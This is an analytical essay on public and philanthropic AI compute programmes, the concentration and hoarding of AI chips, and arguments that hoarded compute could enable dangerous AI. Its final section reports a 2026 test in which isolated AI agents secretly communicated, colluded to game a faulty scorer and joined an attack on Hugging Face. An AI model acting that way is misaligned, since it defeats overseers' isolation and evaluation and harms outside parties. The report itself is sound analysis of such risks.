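Britain has concentrated its early spending on a few large machines. The first stage of the AI Research Resource (AIRR) cost £250 million and paid for two supercomputers, Dawn at the University of Cambridge and the much larger Isambard-AI in Bristol. In November 2026 the government published a baseline evaluation of AIRR by the consultancy London Economics, covering its set-up and first period of operation. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) describes the evaluation's findings as clearly positive.

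The consultants called the speed of the set-up "remarkable" by the standards of government infrastructure, which usually takes years. Researchers at 43 universities carried out 414 projects, and universities used the machines more than anyone else. The vast majority of users surveyed thought the benefits outweighed the time and resources they had spent getting access. About two fifths said access had led to new innovations, products or services.

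Those are good results for a new programme, but a survey of users leaves out everyone who was turned down or never applied. The claim about innovations also relies on users' own judgement, and some users would have produced the same thing on other machines. A companion report puts the return on Britain's public AI computing investments at £6 for every £1 spent. Much of that return must be a forecast, because Isambard-AI only reached full operation in July 2025.

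The machines also age quickly. In a November 2025 ranking of the world's supercomputers, Isambard-AI was 11th and Dawn 92nd. Salmon notes that a year later they had fallen to 15th and 117th, although nothing had gone wrong with either.

During the period that London Economics studied, AIRR had enough capacity for its users, but the consultants warned that demand was already starting to approach that capacity. One reason is Sovereign AI, a government-backed venture fund that invests in technology start-ups and gives them computing time on AIRR. Universities now share the machines with these companies, which have good reason to use as many hours as they can get.

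Unmet demand is difficult to measure. The consultancy Technopolis, in a separate report for the government, estimates current demand for AI computing at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year and expects 1.1 trillion by 2031. Meeting current demand would take around 4 million H100s running day and night, more than twice what OpenAI was using worldwide at the end of 2025. Isambard-AI can deliver at most 47 million hours a year, a little over 0.1% of the estimate, and Dawn adds little to that. Yet Technopolis also estimates that national programmes meet about 15% of Britain's demand for advanced computing.

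Those two numbers can't both measure British demand in chip-hours. The figure in the billions may cover more than Britain, or the 15% may reflect how many respondents use national machines rather than how many hours they need. Technopolis acknowledges that its survey probably over-represents people who already use these machines. I would not use either number to plan a data centre.

In the survey, national facilities account for just under a third of academic usage, while companies rely heavily on commercial clouds. Technopolis also examined five years of publications and found that work referring to AI grew fastest in the arts and humanities, by more than 200%. That growth presumably started from a low base, but a programme built around materials science and fusion will have to decide whether and how to support researchers in those fields.

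The government plans to address the shortage by expanding capacity. In a written answer to Parliament in April 2026, Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, said it would invest up to £2 billion in public computing by 2030 and make AIRR twenty times larger (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). A £750 million supercomputer with a mixture of chip types is due to join AIRR in 2030, according to the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*. The UKRI strategy also includes £36 million to upgrade Dawn and up to £250 million for cloud computing capacity.

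The cloud money equals the whole cost of AIRR's first stage, but it may buy much less computing. According to AI Tech Connect, a technology site, Isambard-AI cost £225 million and has 5,400 Nvidia GH200s, each of which combines a conventional processor with a GPU about as fast as an H100. If those chips run without interruption for five years, an hour on one chip costs about 95 pence, plus electricity and staff. Renting an H100 at the November market rate costs around £2.27 an hour, assuming $1.30 to the pound. A large customer could negotiate a lower rate, and renting would let the programme move to newer chips instead of keeping ones that become outdated. But for machines that researchers will keep busy for years, buying looks considerably cheaper.

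In another objection to renting, the University of Bristol recalls that a decision in Washington in 2026 abruptly took away a frontier model on which British firms had begun to build, and warns that "if you rent your AI from abroad, someone else holds the off switch." The university hosts Isambard-AI and so has an interest in public machines, but its argument is sound as far as it goes. Nobody in Washington can switch off a machine in Bristol as easily as a cloud account, but Britain still needs American suppliers for the next one. According to the UK government's *AI Research Resource*, the programme's partners include AMD, Dell, HPE, Intel and Nvidia, all of which are American.

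### The European Union, California and India

By October 2025 the European Union had chosen 19 of what it calls "AI factories", spread over many countries. Each is a supercomputer with a team that helps people use it for AI. Start-ups and smaller companies can use the machines free for research and development, while academics mostly apply through separate calls for scientific projects. The most powerful machine is JUPITER in Jülich, Germany, with about 24,000 GH200 chips.

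A researcher in a small member state can therefore use a machine that no university there could buy. But the sites vary widely in size, and a few large training runs need many chips in one place. To address this, the European Commission also plans "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each, which it wants private investors to help pay for. Those investors will expect a return, so academics can't count on getting much computing time there.

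California's CalCompute is still a plan. SB 53, a 2025 state law that also imposes safety duties on frontier developers, provides for a consortium to design a public cloud for research that is safe, ethical, equitable and sustainable. The cloud would preferably be housed at the University of California, and the consortium must report to the legislature by 1 January 2027. The work depends on funding in a state budget, and buying the chips would cost far more than designing the cloud.

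India chose to subsidise rented chips rather than build a national machine first. Under the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in 2024, private providers offer GPUs to start-ups, researchers and students through a government portal, and the state pays part of the bill. By late 2025 the scheme listed about 38,000 chips of various types, at a subsidised average of roughly 65 rupees an hour, well under a dollar. It could grow quickly because the providers bought the hardware. Public money does go to cloud companies, as critics of NAIRR feared, but several providers compete on price, which makes the scheme easier to defend than a contract with only the largest provider.

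### Donated computing power

Philanthropists can now match or exceed the funding of public programmes. In November 2026 the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois announced a $334 million grant from Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. The grant will fund the purchase and operation of Garnet, a system built on Nvidia's Blackwell chips that should open in mid-2027, according to NCSA (2026). It is more than three times the total funding for the NSF's programme of state and regional hubs.

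Garnet will belong to a network that also includes Johns Hopkins University and the University of Chicago. The universities own and operate the machines, so researchers would keep the chips they already use if the foundation withdrew its support. Those chips could easily go unreplaced, however, even though the announcement promises a system that keeps up with new hardware. Researchers around the world will have access, with some time reserved for Illinois. The network also pays for expert support and lasting software, which donations of computers usually lack.

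Other donors offer time on their own clusters. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, founded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, invites teams that want to build large biological models to apply for at least 96 GPUs, according to Granted AI's *Chan Zuckerberg Initiative AI Meets Biology GPU Compute Research RFA* (2026). This minimum is unusual because most programmes set a maximum. It makes sense for experiments that no campus cluster can run, but it excludes almost everyone else, since the median academic paper uses four GPUs.

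Companies often have commercial reasons to donate computing. Amazon announced $110 million in 2024 for university research on Trainium, its own AI chip. Most AI software works best on Nvidia hardware, so each academic who writes good code for Trainium makes Amazon's chip easier to sell. Google's free programme, which supplied Marin, benefits Google in a similar way. Neither motive makes the research worse, and both companies let academics publish. But a group may spend its first months rewriting code for an unfamiliar chip, and may have to do so again when the donation ends.

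The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, set up a cluster that offered AI safety researchers free use of 256 A100s. Many experiments in the field involve fine-tuning open-weight models or examining their internal workings, and the cluster is large enough to be useful for these, though not for pretraining a large model. Because the cluster is for safety research, applicants also don't have to persuade reviewers from fusion or drug discovery that their subject is worth studying.

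### The gap with company clusters

These machines can be compared in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same speed. An A100 performs about 32% as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100, and a GH200 counts as one H100. The comparison leaves out memory and the connections between chips, which also affect training.

The company in the table is SpaceX, and the cluster is Colossus 1 in Memphis, the older of its two. Elon Musk said in July 2025 that it had 230,000 GPUs, including 30,000 Blackwell GPUs, each of which counts as about two and a half H100s. The last column shows how long each machine would take to repeat the training of OLMo 2 32B if nobody else were using it. That training takes about 800,000 H100-hours at 40% utilisation.

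| Cluster | AI chips | H100-equivalents | Time to train OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | 256 A100s | 80 | 14 months |
| Isambard-AI | 5,400 GH200s | 5,400 | 6 days |
| JUPITER | 24,000 GH200s | 24,000 | 33 hours |
| Colossus 1 | 230,000, mixed | 275,000 | 3 hours |

Isambard-AI has about a fiftieth of the computing power of Colossus 1, and hundreds of projects share it. Even if it ran nothing else, it would need nearly 14 years to do the amount of arithmetic estimated for GPT-6 Astra. A twentyfold expansion of AIRR would give Britain less than half the computing power that one company had at a single site in 2025.

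Most programmes don't aim to match these clusters, and retraining GPT-6 Astra only to show that a university could do it would be a poor use of public money. Hundreds of projects with a few thousand computing hours each probably produce more knowledge than one project with all the hours. Small allocations are a problem when a question only arises in very large models, or when outsiders want to check a company's claim by repeating its training. No allocation in these programmes is nearly large enough for that.

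The US Department of Energy has planned machines closer in size to those of the AI companies. Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, announced two systems with Nvidia and Oracle. Equinox would have 10,000 Blackwell chips and Solstice 100,000, equivalent to about 250,000 H100s and almost as large as Colossus 1 was in 2025. In the meantime, Oracle was to let the department use Oracle's computing resources. The laboratory intends the new systems for energy, security and discovery science, so academics studying how language models learn will compete for computing time with people who design reactors and weapons.

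## What it means for computing power to be concentrated or hoarded

SpaceX owns Colossus 1, the company cluster in the comparison above, but Anthropic now decides what its chips compute. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent the whole site to Anthropic, a direct competitor of SpaceX's own AI division, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Either company could be said to "have" this computing power, because people use that word for four different things: owning chips, controlling who may use them, using them, and being able to buy the next ones.

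### One cluster, several holders

According to a SpaceX filing quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, and either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. If the payment covered only Colossus 1, Anthropic would be paying about $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour, nearly twice the November market rate. The actual price is lower by an unknown amount because the payment also covers capacity at Colossus 2.

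SpaceX, the cloud provider in this deal, owns the chips, and Anthropic, probably its largest AI customer, uses them. Nvidia designed the chips and has no control over how they are used now, but it decides who gets its next chips and when, so SpaceX and Anthropic both depend on it to expand.

Control is harder to assign, because Anthropic can run what it likes while the contract lasts, but SpaceX can take the machines back with three months' notice. OpenAI's training run for GPT-4 took about that long. Anthropic could perhaps finish a run after receiving notice, but it couldn't plan to use the same chips for the next one.

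Ownership and use can also be divided. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that outside investors own part of some of these data centres through companies set up for the purpose. Epoch AI also points out that when Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, OpenAI may earn money from chips it cannot switch to research. Counting those chips would add about 25% to OpenAI's total.

Compute concentration means that a few actors own, control or use most AI chips. The ability to buy future chips also matters because it shows where concentration is heading. A regulator who looked only at ownership would find SpaceX but overlook Anthropic, even though someone could build a dangerous system with chips they don't own.

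### How concentrated each layer is

Nvidia leads in chip design, but Google, one of its customers, is a serious competitor. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google holds around 25% of all AI compute sold since 2022, and about three quarters of that comes from its own TPU chips. Google's chips therefore make up almost a fifth of the world total. Nvidia's share must be below about four fifths, and chips from Amazon, AMD and Huawei reduce it further. The other hyperscalers (the companies with the largest fleets of data centres) still rely mainly on Nvidia.

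Chip manufacturing is far more concentrated than chip design. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design chips but don't make them, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of their advanced ones. Google can do without Nvidia because it designs its own chips, but it still needs TSMC to manufacture them. ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that sells the machines TSMC uses to print the finest circuit patterns.

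Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google holds about 25%, Meta about 10%, and the other three about 36% combined.

Shares of the cloud market are easier to find than shares of AI computing power, but the cloud market also includes storage, databases and ordinary servers, and it excludes Meta, which has no cloud business. Amazon has about 28% of the world market, Microsoft 21% and Google 14%, according to *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026). *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) puts total spending at $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026. *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud revenue for the quarter was $46 billion, which is about 27% of that total.

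Competition authorities often summarise market shares with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of their squares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The three largest clouds contribute 28² + 21² + 14² = 1,421, and the many smaller firms add perhaps 100, so the cloud market is below that threshold. A manufacturer with 90% of its market would contribute 8,100 on its own, and TSMC's share of advanced AI chip manufacturing is probably at least that high.

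The index helps authorities judge whether a merger could raise prices, but it is a poor guide to whether a company holds a dangerous amount of compute. A company with 5% of the world's AI compute adds only 25 points to the index, yet 5% of the chips running at the end of 2025 was about 800,000 H100-equivalents. That is enough to repeat GPT-6 Astra's training in about five weeks, based on an estimate of the compute it used.

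AI developers' use of chips is more evenly spread than ownership. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
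| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

Together the five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or about 38% of the roughly 16 million that Epoch AI estimates were in operation. That estimate assumes that chips take three months to go from sale to use. If they take six months, the world total falls to 12 million and the five developers' share rises to about half. Much of the rest probably goes to smaller developers, open-weight models, and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

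Their share may not stay that low. Epoch AI works through a simple case in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their computing power every year, while the world total triples:

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

The two companies would reach 40% in about two and a half years and more than 80% in five. Epoch AI calls this projection naive, and growth would have to slow as fewer chips were left to take over from others. After that, the two companies could expand only as fast as the industry could build. Investment in AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026.

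### Anthropic's claims on future chips

The best public evidence of who can buy the next chips comes from Anthropic, which had to disclose its contracts to prospective shareholders. On 2 November 2026, it reported about $895.4 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for compute and infrastructure (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). An amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion, with payments running to 2045 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*).

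Anthropic's firm commitments are smaller than the headline figure of $895.4 billion. About $213.8 billion of that depends on conditions or comes with a right to terminate, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), which leaves about $682 billion. An earlier draft of the prospectus, with a total of $518 billion, shows how much the contracts differ. The terms below come from a Reuters report, KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*.

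| Supplier | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic get out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | $161.2 billion | not given | Only if a party defaults |
| Google | $111.1 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | No, it pays for any shortfall |
| Amazon | $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | No, on similar terms |
| SpaceX | up to $84.5 billion | through 2029 | Mostly, with 90 days' notice |
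| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Microsoft |
| AMD | over $20 billion | not given | Not given |

These sums are large even for Anthropic. It owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months from October 2026, and its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion. Unless its revenue keeps growing, the commitments will exceed it. At the November market rate, $70.7 billion would rent about 2.7 million H100s around the clock for a year, more than twice what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

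Anthropic has a financial reason to commit so far ahead. It blamed its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mainly on compute bought under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year deals. But long contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft tie it to companies that invest in it, buy its models and compete with it. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs". They may also learn about Anthropic's plans from its orders.

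Anthropic has begun leasing dedicated data centres so that it depends less on rivals for computing power. Its partners find the land and power and run the buildings, and Anthropic leases the computing equipment. It still won't own most of the chips, but it will control them, because no rival will be able to reassign them.

### When a reserve becomes a hoard

Compute hoarding means acquiring or reserving more compute than present work needs, either to have it ready for later or to keep it from others. Present work includes jobs already planned in some detail, so a research group that books 64 chips for a training run it has planned for next month isn't hoarding.

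A definition of hoarding should also allow for some spare capacity. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, jobs arrive at random for one machine, and the average wait is u/(1 − u) times the average length of a job, where u is the share of time the machine is busy. At 80% use, the average wait is four times the length of a job, and at 95% it is nineteen times. An operator who keeps a fifth of its chips free may want to answer users promptly and have replacements when something breaks.

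A company that owns a million chips because of economies of scale concentrates computing power, but it isn't hoarding if all the chips are busy with useful work. A professor who keeps eight GPUs idle so that the neighbouring laboratory can't use them is hoarding, though eight GPUs are too few to affect concentration.

A developer with a ten-year contract, such as Anthropic's with Amazon, is harder to classify. Most of the chips it will use don't exist yet, so the contract takes nothing from anyone today, and Amazon may build more because it has a guaranteed buyer. But when chips are short, developers who signed early get theirs before most others. EconoTimes describes Anthropic as having secured capacity before demand is clear, which comes close to the definition of hoarding. I would call the contract hoarding only if Anthropic reserved far more capacity than it forecast needing, or left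 delivered chips idle when it could release them to others.

A provider that refuses to serve rivals is hoarding only if it has chips to spare. Google would be hoarding, for example, if it turned Anthropic away while TPUs sat idle. If Google's own work filled every TPU, turning Anthropic away would still concentrate use and might raise a competition problem, but it would not be hoarding. The two cases may be hard to tell apart in practice, because a provider can keep surplus chips busy with experiments of little value.

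The definition fits a state stockpile best. Suppose a government bought 10,000 H100s at their release price and stored them for an emergency. They would cost $340 million, and nobody else could use them. This would be hoarding even if the purpose were good, and it would be a bad way to prepare. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI, so after four years the same computing power would cost only about 35% as much. A government would do better to run the machines for researchers and keep the right to take them over in a crisis. However, chips can also become scarcer, as the rise in H100 rental prices in 2026 showed, and stocking up before that rise would have seemed wise for a while.

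Idle machines are hoarded only if their owner knows that others want them and keeps them back anyway. A university with idle machines is usually just wasting computing power. It may have bought a cluster for a project that ended, or split its chips among departments that are busy at different times. Pooling idle GPUs, as Shu and colleagues suggest, would reduce this waste.

### Why a few companies end up with most of the chips

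Large fixed costs are one cause of concentration. For example, if a chip costs $1 billion to design, a company that makes a million of them spends $1,000 per chip on design, while one that makes 20,000 spends $50,000. Only a company that needs huge numbers of chips itself or has many customers can afford to start. Data centres also have large fixed costs, for power connections, cooling and networks. A large training run needs closely connected chips, so ten small sites can't easily replace one big one.

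Long contracts add to this advantage. A company that can promise to pay for ten years gets cheaper compute and helps its supplier borrow money to build. A start-up with eighteen months of funding or a research group with a three-year grant pays the short-term rate. The company with cheap compute can then train better models, earn more and sign the next contract.

Customers also find it hard to leave. In *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, the European Commission attributes this particularly to proprietary technical features and finds that heavy investment in AI services reinforces their dependence.

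### What pulls the other way

New cloud companies have grown quickly by renting out mostly AI chips. CoreWeave supplies OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. SpaceX first built computing capacity for its own models and now rents capacity to competitors. In the third quarter of 2026, SpaceX and Anthropic entered the research firm Synergy's list of the ten largest cloud infrastructure companies for the first time. The old leaders are also taking business from each other. Google's market share rose by three percentage points in a year, while Amazon's fell by three.

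But new entrants have not yet made ownership of the chips less concentrated. The five largest owners increased their share of the chips by eight percentage points in less than two years, during the same boom that made CoreWeave large. Microsoft also rents some chips from new cloud companies and rents them out to its own customers, so a new company's chips may still reach customers through Microsoft. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together still took 67% of cloud spending in the second quarter of 2026 (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*).

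Rival chips have had more effect, at least on Nvidia. Amazon's Project Rainier site in Indiana gave Anthropic Trainium chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s by the end of 2025. Anthropic depends less on any one supplier because it has written software that distributes its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, though doing so took years and a lot of money. However, the two strongest alternatives to Nvidia's chips belong to Google and Amazon, so a customer who switches to them relies more on a hyperscaler. AMD sells to anyone, but it agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as part of its supply deal, which suggests that Nvidia's rivals still have to offer more than a good chip.

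On 8 December 2026 the European Commission designated Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that imposes extra duties on the largest digital platforms. They are the first cloud services to be designated. A service normally qualifies if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business customers in the EU and its owner passes a financial test. Cloud providers had avoided designation because they mostly sell to organisations, whose individual users are hard to count. Neither AWS nor Azure met the numerical thresholds, but the Commission can also designate a service after an investigation. It did so here, following a preliminary finding in June reported in PYMNTS's *Amazon and Microsoft Cloud Businesses Could Face Greater EU Regulation* (2026).

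Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply, until June 2027, and can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover if they don't. As Kirkwood explains, they must let customers move their data continuously and in real time, and must not restrict switching between software services on their clouds. *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Amazon has said it will challenge the decision in court, and that Microsoft objects that the Commission left out Google. Microsoft has a point, since Google owns more AI compute than anyone else and its cloud sales grew by 103% in a year. But the Commission was judging the whole EU cloud market, where Amazon and Microsoft are the two largest providers.

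These rules don't require university groups to do anything, and the groups may benefit a little. Separately, from January 2027, EU law will stop providers from charging switching fees to customers who leave for a competitor, according to GeekRadar's *The EU names AWS and Azure cloud gatekeepers* (2026). A group that moved the 65 checkpoints from the earlier example to another cloud would save about $440, but rewriting its code for a different chip could take months.

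None of these duties limits how many chips a company may own or requires it to rent them to a rival. Few of the Act's provisions were written with cloud computing in mind. In November 2025 the Commission opened another investigation, into whether the Act can deal with unfair practices in the cloud, and The Brussels Times' *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns* (2026) reports that it is still open.

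## The argument that hoarded computing power enables dangerous AI

Competition law treats a huge stock of chips as a problem for customers and rivals. Some people who work on AI safety worry about something else: whoever holds enough chips might build AI that nobody else can stop. Their argument has four premises:

1. More compute yields more capable AI, because it allows larger training runs, more experiments and more running copies.
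2. Past some level of capability, AI can do grave harm.
3. An actor with a large share of the world's compute can reach that level first, or without others noticing.
4. Others could not then stop that actor.

Hoarding is the source of the danger only if all four claims are true. If a large share of compute gives no real lead, powerful AI may still be dangerous, but it matters little who has the most chips. If others can step in, a hoard is still worrying, but they can contain it.

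### Larger runs, more experiments, more copies

Larger training runs have improved language models in a remarkably regular way. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describe the relationship between compute and performance as a power law. The DeepMind team behind the rule of 20 tokens per parameter fitted a formula of this kind to more than 400 training runs in 2022:

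error = 1.69 + 406.4 / parameters^0.34 + 410.7 / tokens^0.28

The error measures how badly a model predicts the next token. The 1.69 remains however large the model is, because nobody can predict text perfectly. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 140 billion training tokens, the formula gives an error of 2.18. For one with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, it gives 1.94. The second run takes a hundred times as much compute and halves the avoidable part of the error, from 0.49 to 0.25. Another hundredfold increase would halve it again, to 0.12. The gains are reliable, but each one takes far more compute than the last, which favours whoever has the most chips.

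A lower prediction error does not guarantee any particular skill, though, and bigger pretraining runs account for less of AI's progress than they used to. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. These models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. Epoch AI dates the start of the faster growth to April 2024, before the first reasoning models, so those models may not explain all of it.

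But reasoning models also need a lot of compute, both for reinforcement learning and for every long answer they produce. McCandlish's remarks about the Claude models suggest that the size of a pretraining run has become a worse guide to what a model can do. Capability still depends on compute, but developers now use more of it outside pretraining.

One of those ways is to have AI do the research. An AI agent is a model that works through a task on its own, for example by writing code, running it and fixing the errors. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives figures OpenAI published in November on the agents its researchers use. In October, agents working without human help completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

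Agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise since March does not measure improvement in the agents alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote and that people still decided what to work on.

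The median OpenAI researcher's daily use of coding agents was worth $2,400 at the company's list prices in October, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, finds the same rate of growth. For the heaviest-using tenth of researchers, the figure was at least $23,000 a day. OpenAI does not pay its own list prices, although Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes this as a compute bill. At the November market rate, $2,400 would rent about 34 H100s for a day. The median researcher probably uses fewer chips than that, because list prices normally include a profit. The typical academic in Khandelwal's survey had four GPUs in total.

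If AI agents reach the level of expert researchers, the number of copies a company can run will matter a great deal. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that one leading developer's current computing power could then run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, provided running costs stay near today's.

A rough calculation gives a similar number. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token. At 2 FLOP per parameter, each token takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP. An H100 running at 10% of its peak speed performs 10^14 FLOP per second, so it can produce 500 tokens a second, enough for ten copies writing 50 tokens a second each. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 870,000 H100-equivalents for research and development, which could run nearly nine million copies. Leading models may use more parameters per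 token, and long documents take up extra memory, so the true number could be several times lower.

### Would research run out of chips?

Running nine million copies would leave OpenAI's researchers, human or artificial, with no chips for experiments. Sceptics cite this against the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up AI research so much that years of progress take months or less. They argue that researchers learn what works by running experiments, which take compute, so most of a million new researchers would be left waiting for chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the compute that runs automated researchers from the compute for experiments, and acknowledges that a shortage of the second could hold back progress.

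Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that partly replace each other. Applied to AI research, with today's values of compute, labour and speed all set to 1, it reads:

speed of progress = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ measures how easily labour can replace compute. If ρ is negative and compute stays fixed, progress can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ) times its current speed, however many researchers join. Epoch AI took an estimate from American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. At that value, an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers would speed up progress only about sixfold.

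The ceiling is extremely sensitive to ρ, rising from 32 times today's speed at −0.2 to about a thousand times at −0.1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note from Forethought, an institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a range of −1.2 to −0.15 for economic estimates of ρ, which puts the ceiling at roughly 2 to 100 times today's speed.

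Forethought doubts that these estimates apply to AI, because they come from industries where the ratio of workers to equipment varied about twofold, while AI labour could grow many thousandfold. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. More efficient algorithms also let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips, which has no equivalent in a washing-machine factory.

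A sceptic can reply that small experiments reveal little about very large models, so useful tests must grow with the largest training runs. Forethought answers that these runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute over the past ten years. The world therefore had enough compute for fewer and fewer tests at nearly full size, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is a good answer, but companies also hired many more researchers in those years, which could have offset the effect of having fewer tests.

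Forethought's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. It estimates a 10 to 40% chance of an intelligence explosion despite limited compute. It defines such an explosion as software progress, in less than a year, equivalent to at least a 100,000-fold increase in training compute. Forethought describes the note as rough, and the range mostly reflects judgement.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure directly how easily compute and researchers can replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their simpler model, the two replaced each other easily. When they allowed for the growing size of frontier models, each was of little use without the other. With so little data, the answer depends on which assumption one makes about experiments.

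In response to a hypothetical question in the November report, the median OpenAI researcher would have given up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its staff, to keep the agents. This suggests that agents can make up for some lost compute, but it is weak evidence of what would happen with a thousand times as much AI labour.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI progress already sustains its own acceleration. It does if a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the rate of new improvements by more than 1%, with human labour and compute held fixed. Better algorithms can make the next discovery easier or harder to find, but they also produce more capable AI, which helps with the search. In their calibration, the threshold is met if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by at least 15%.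 They estimate that each point now raises it by about 9%, and they think this effect is growing.

Chan and colleagues think AI could speed up research more after full automation. They cite estimates from three areas of AI research in which growth in AI labour would more than offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. If that held and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. This does not contradict the result from Cunningham's team, which estimates today's effect, while Chan's team describes a company in which AI already does all the research.

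The argument about hoarding depends little on whether experiments limit AI progress. The actor with the most chips can run the most experiments or, if few experiments are needed, the most AI systems doing research. A large share of compute would lose its value only if progress came to depend on a few clever ideas that anyone could find and use with little hardware.

### Three kinds of grave harm

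The second premise covers three dangers that need very different amounts of compute. Someone can deliberately misuse AI to hurt others, for example by breaking into computers or designing a pathogen. A developer can lose control of its AI, which then does harm that nobody ordered. Or whoever holds the compute can use an obedient AI to take power.

People already misuse AI. Goemans and colleagues cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in the autumn of 2025. Chan and colleagues think defenders, who also have AI, may be able to keep up in computer security, but they are less hopeful about biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient.

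People can misuse AI in these ways without hoarding computing power, because they mainly need access to a good model. The group that used Claude Code was using another company's model. A large holder of computing power could, however, make many more attempts at once, and no provider could refuse its requests.

The best evidence on loss of control comes from a July 2026 test of hacking skills in which OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within days, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. About 700 of these agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models.

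A fault in the test made many of the agents' tasks impossible to solve, and the agents worked together to find a general way to cheat. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed parts of them on. Some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk so that the others could learn from the results. METR found that the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone. This matters for the argument about hoarding because it means that a thousand copies working together can sometimes do things that one copy cannot do in a thousand attempts.

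*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, reports that agents most often joined the attack to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, and it would be wrong to describe the incident as an attempt by AI to take power.

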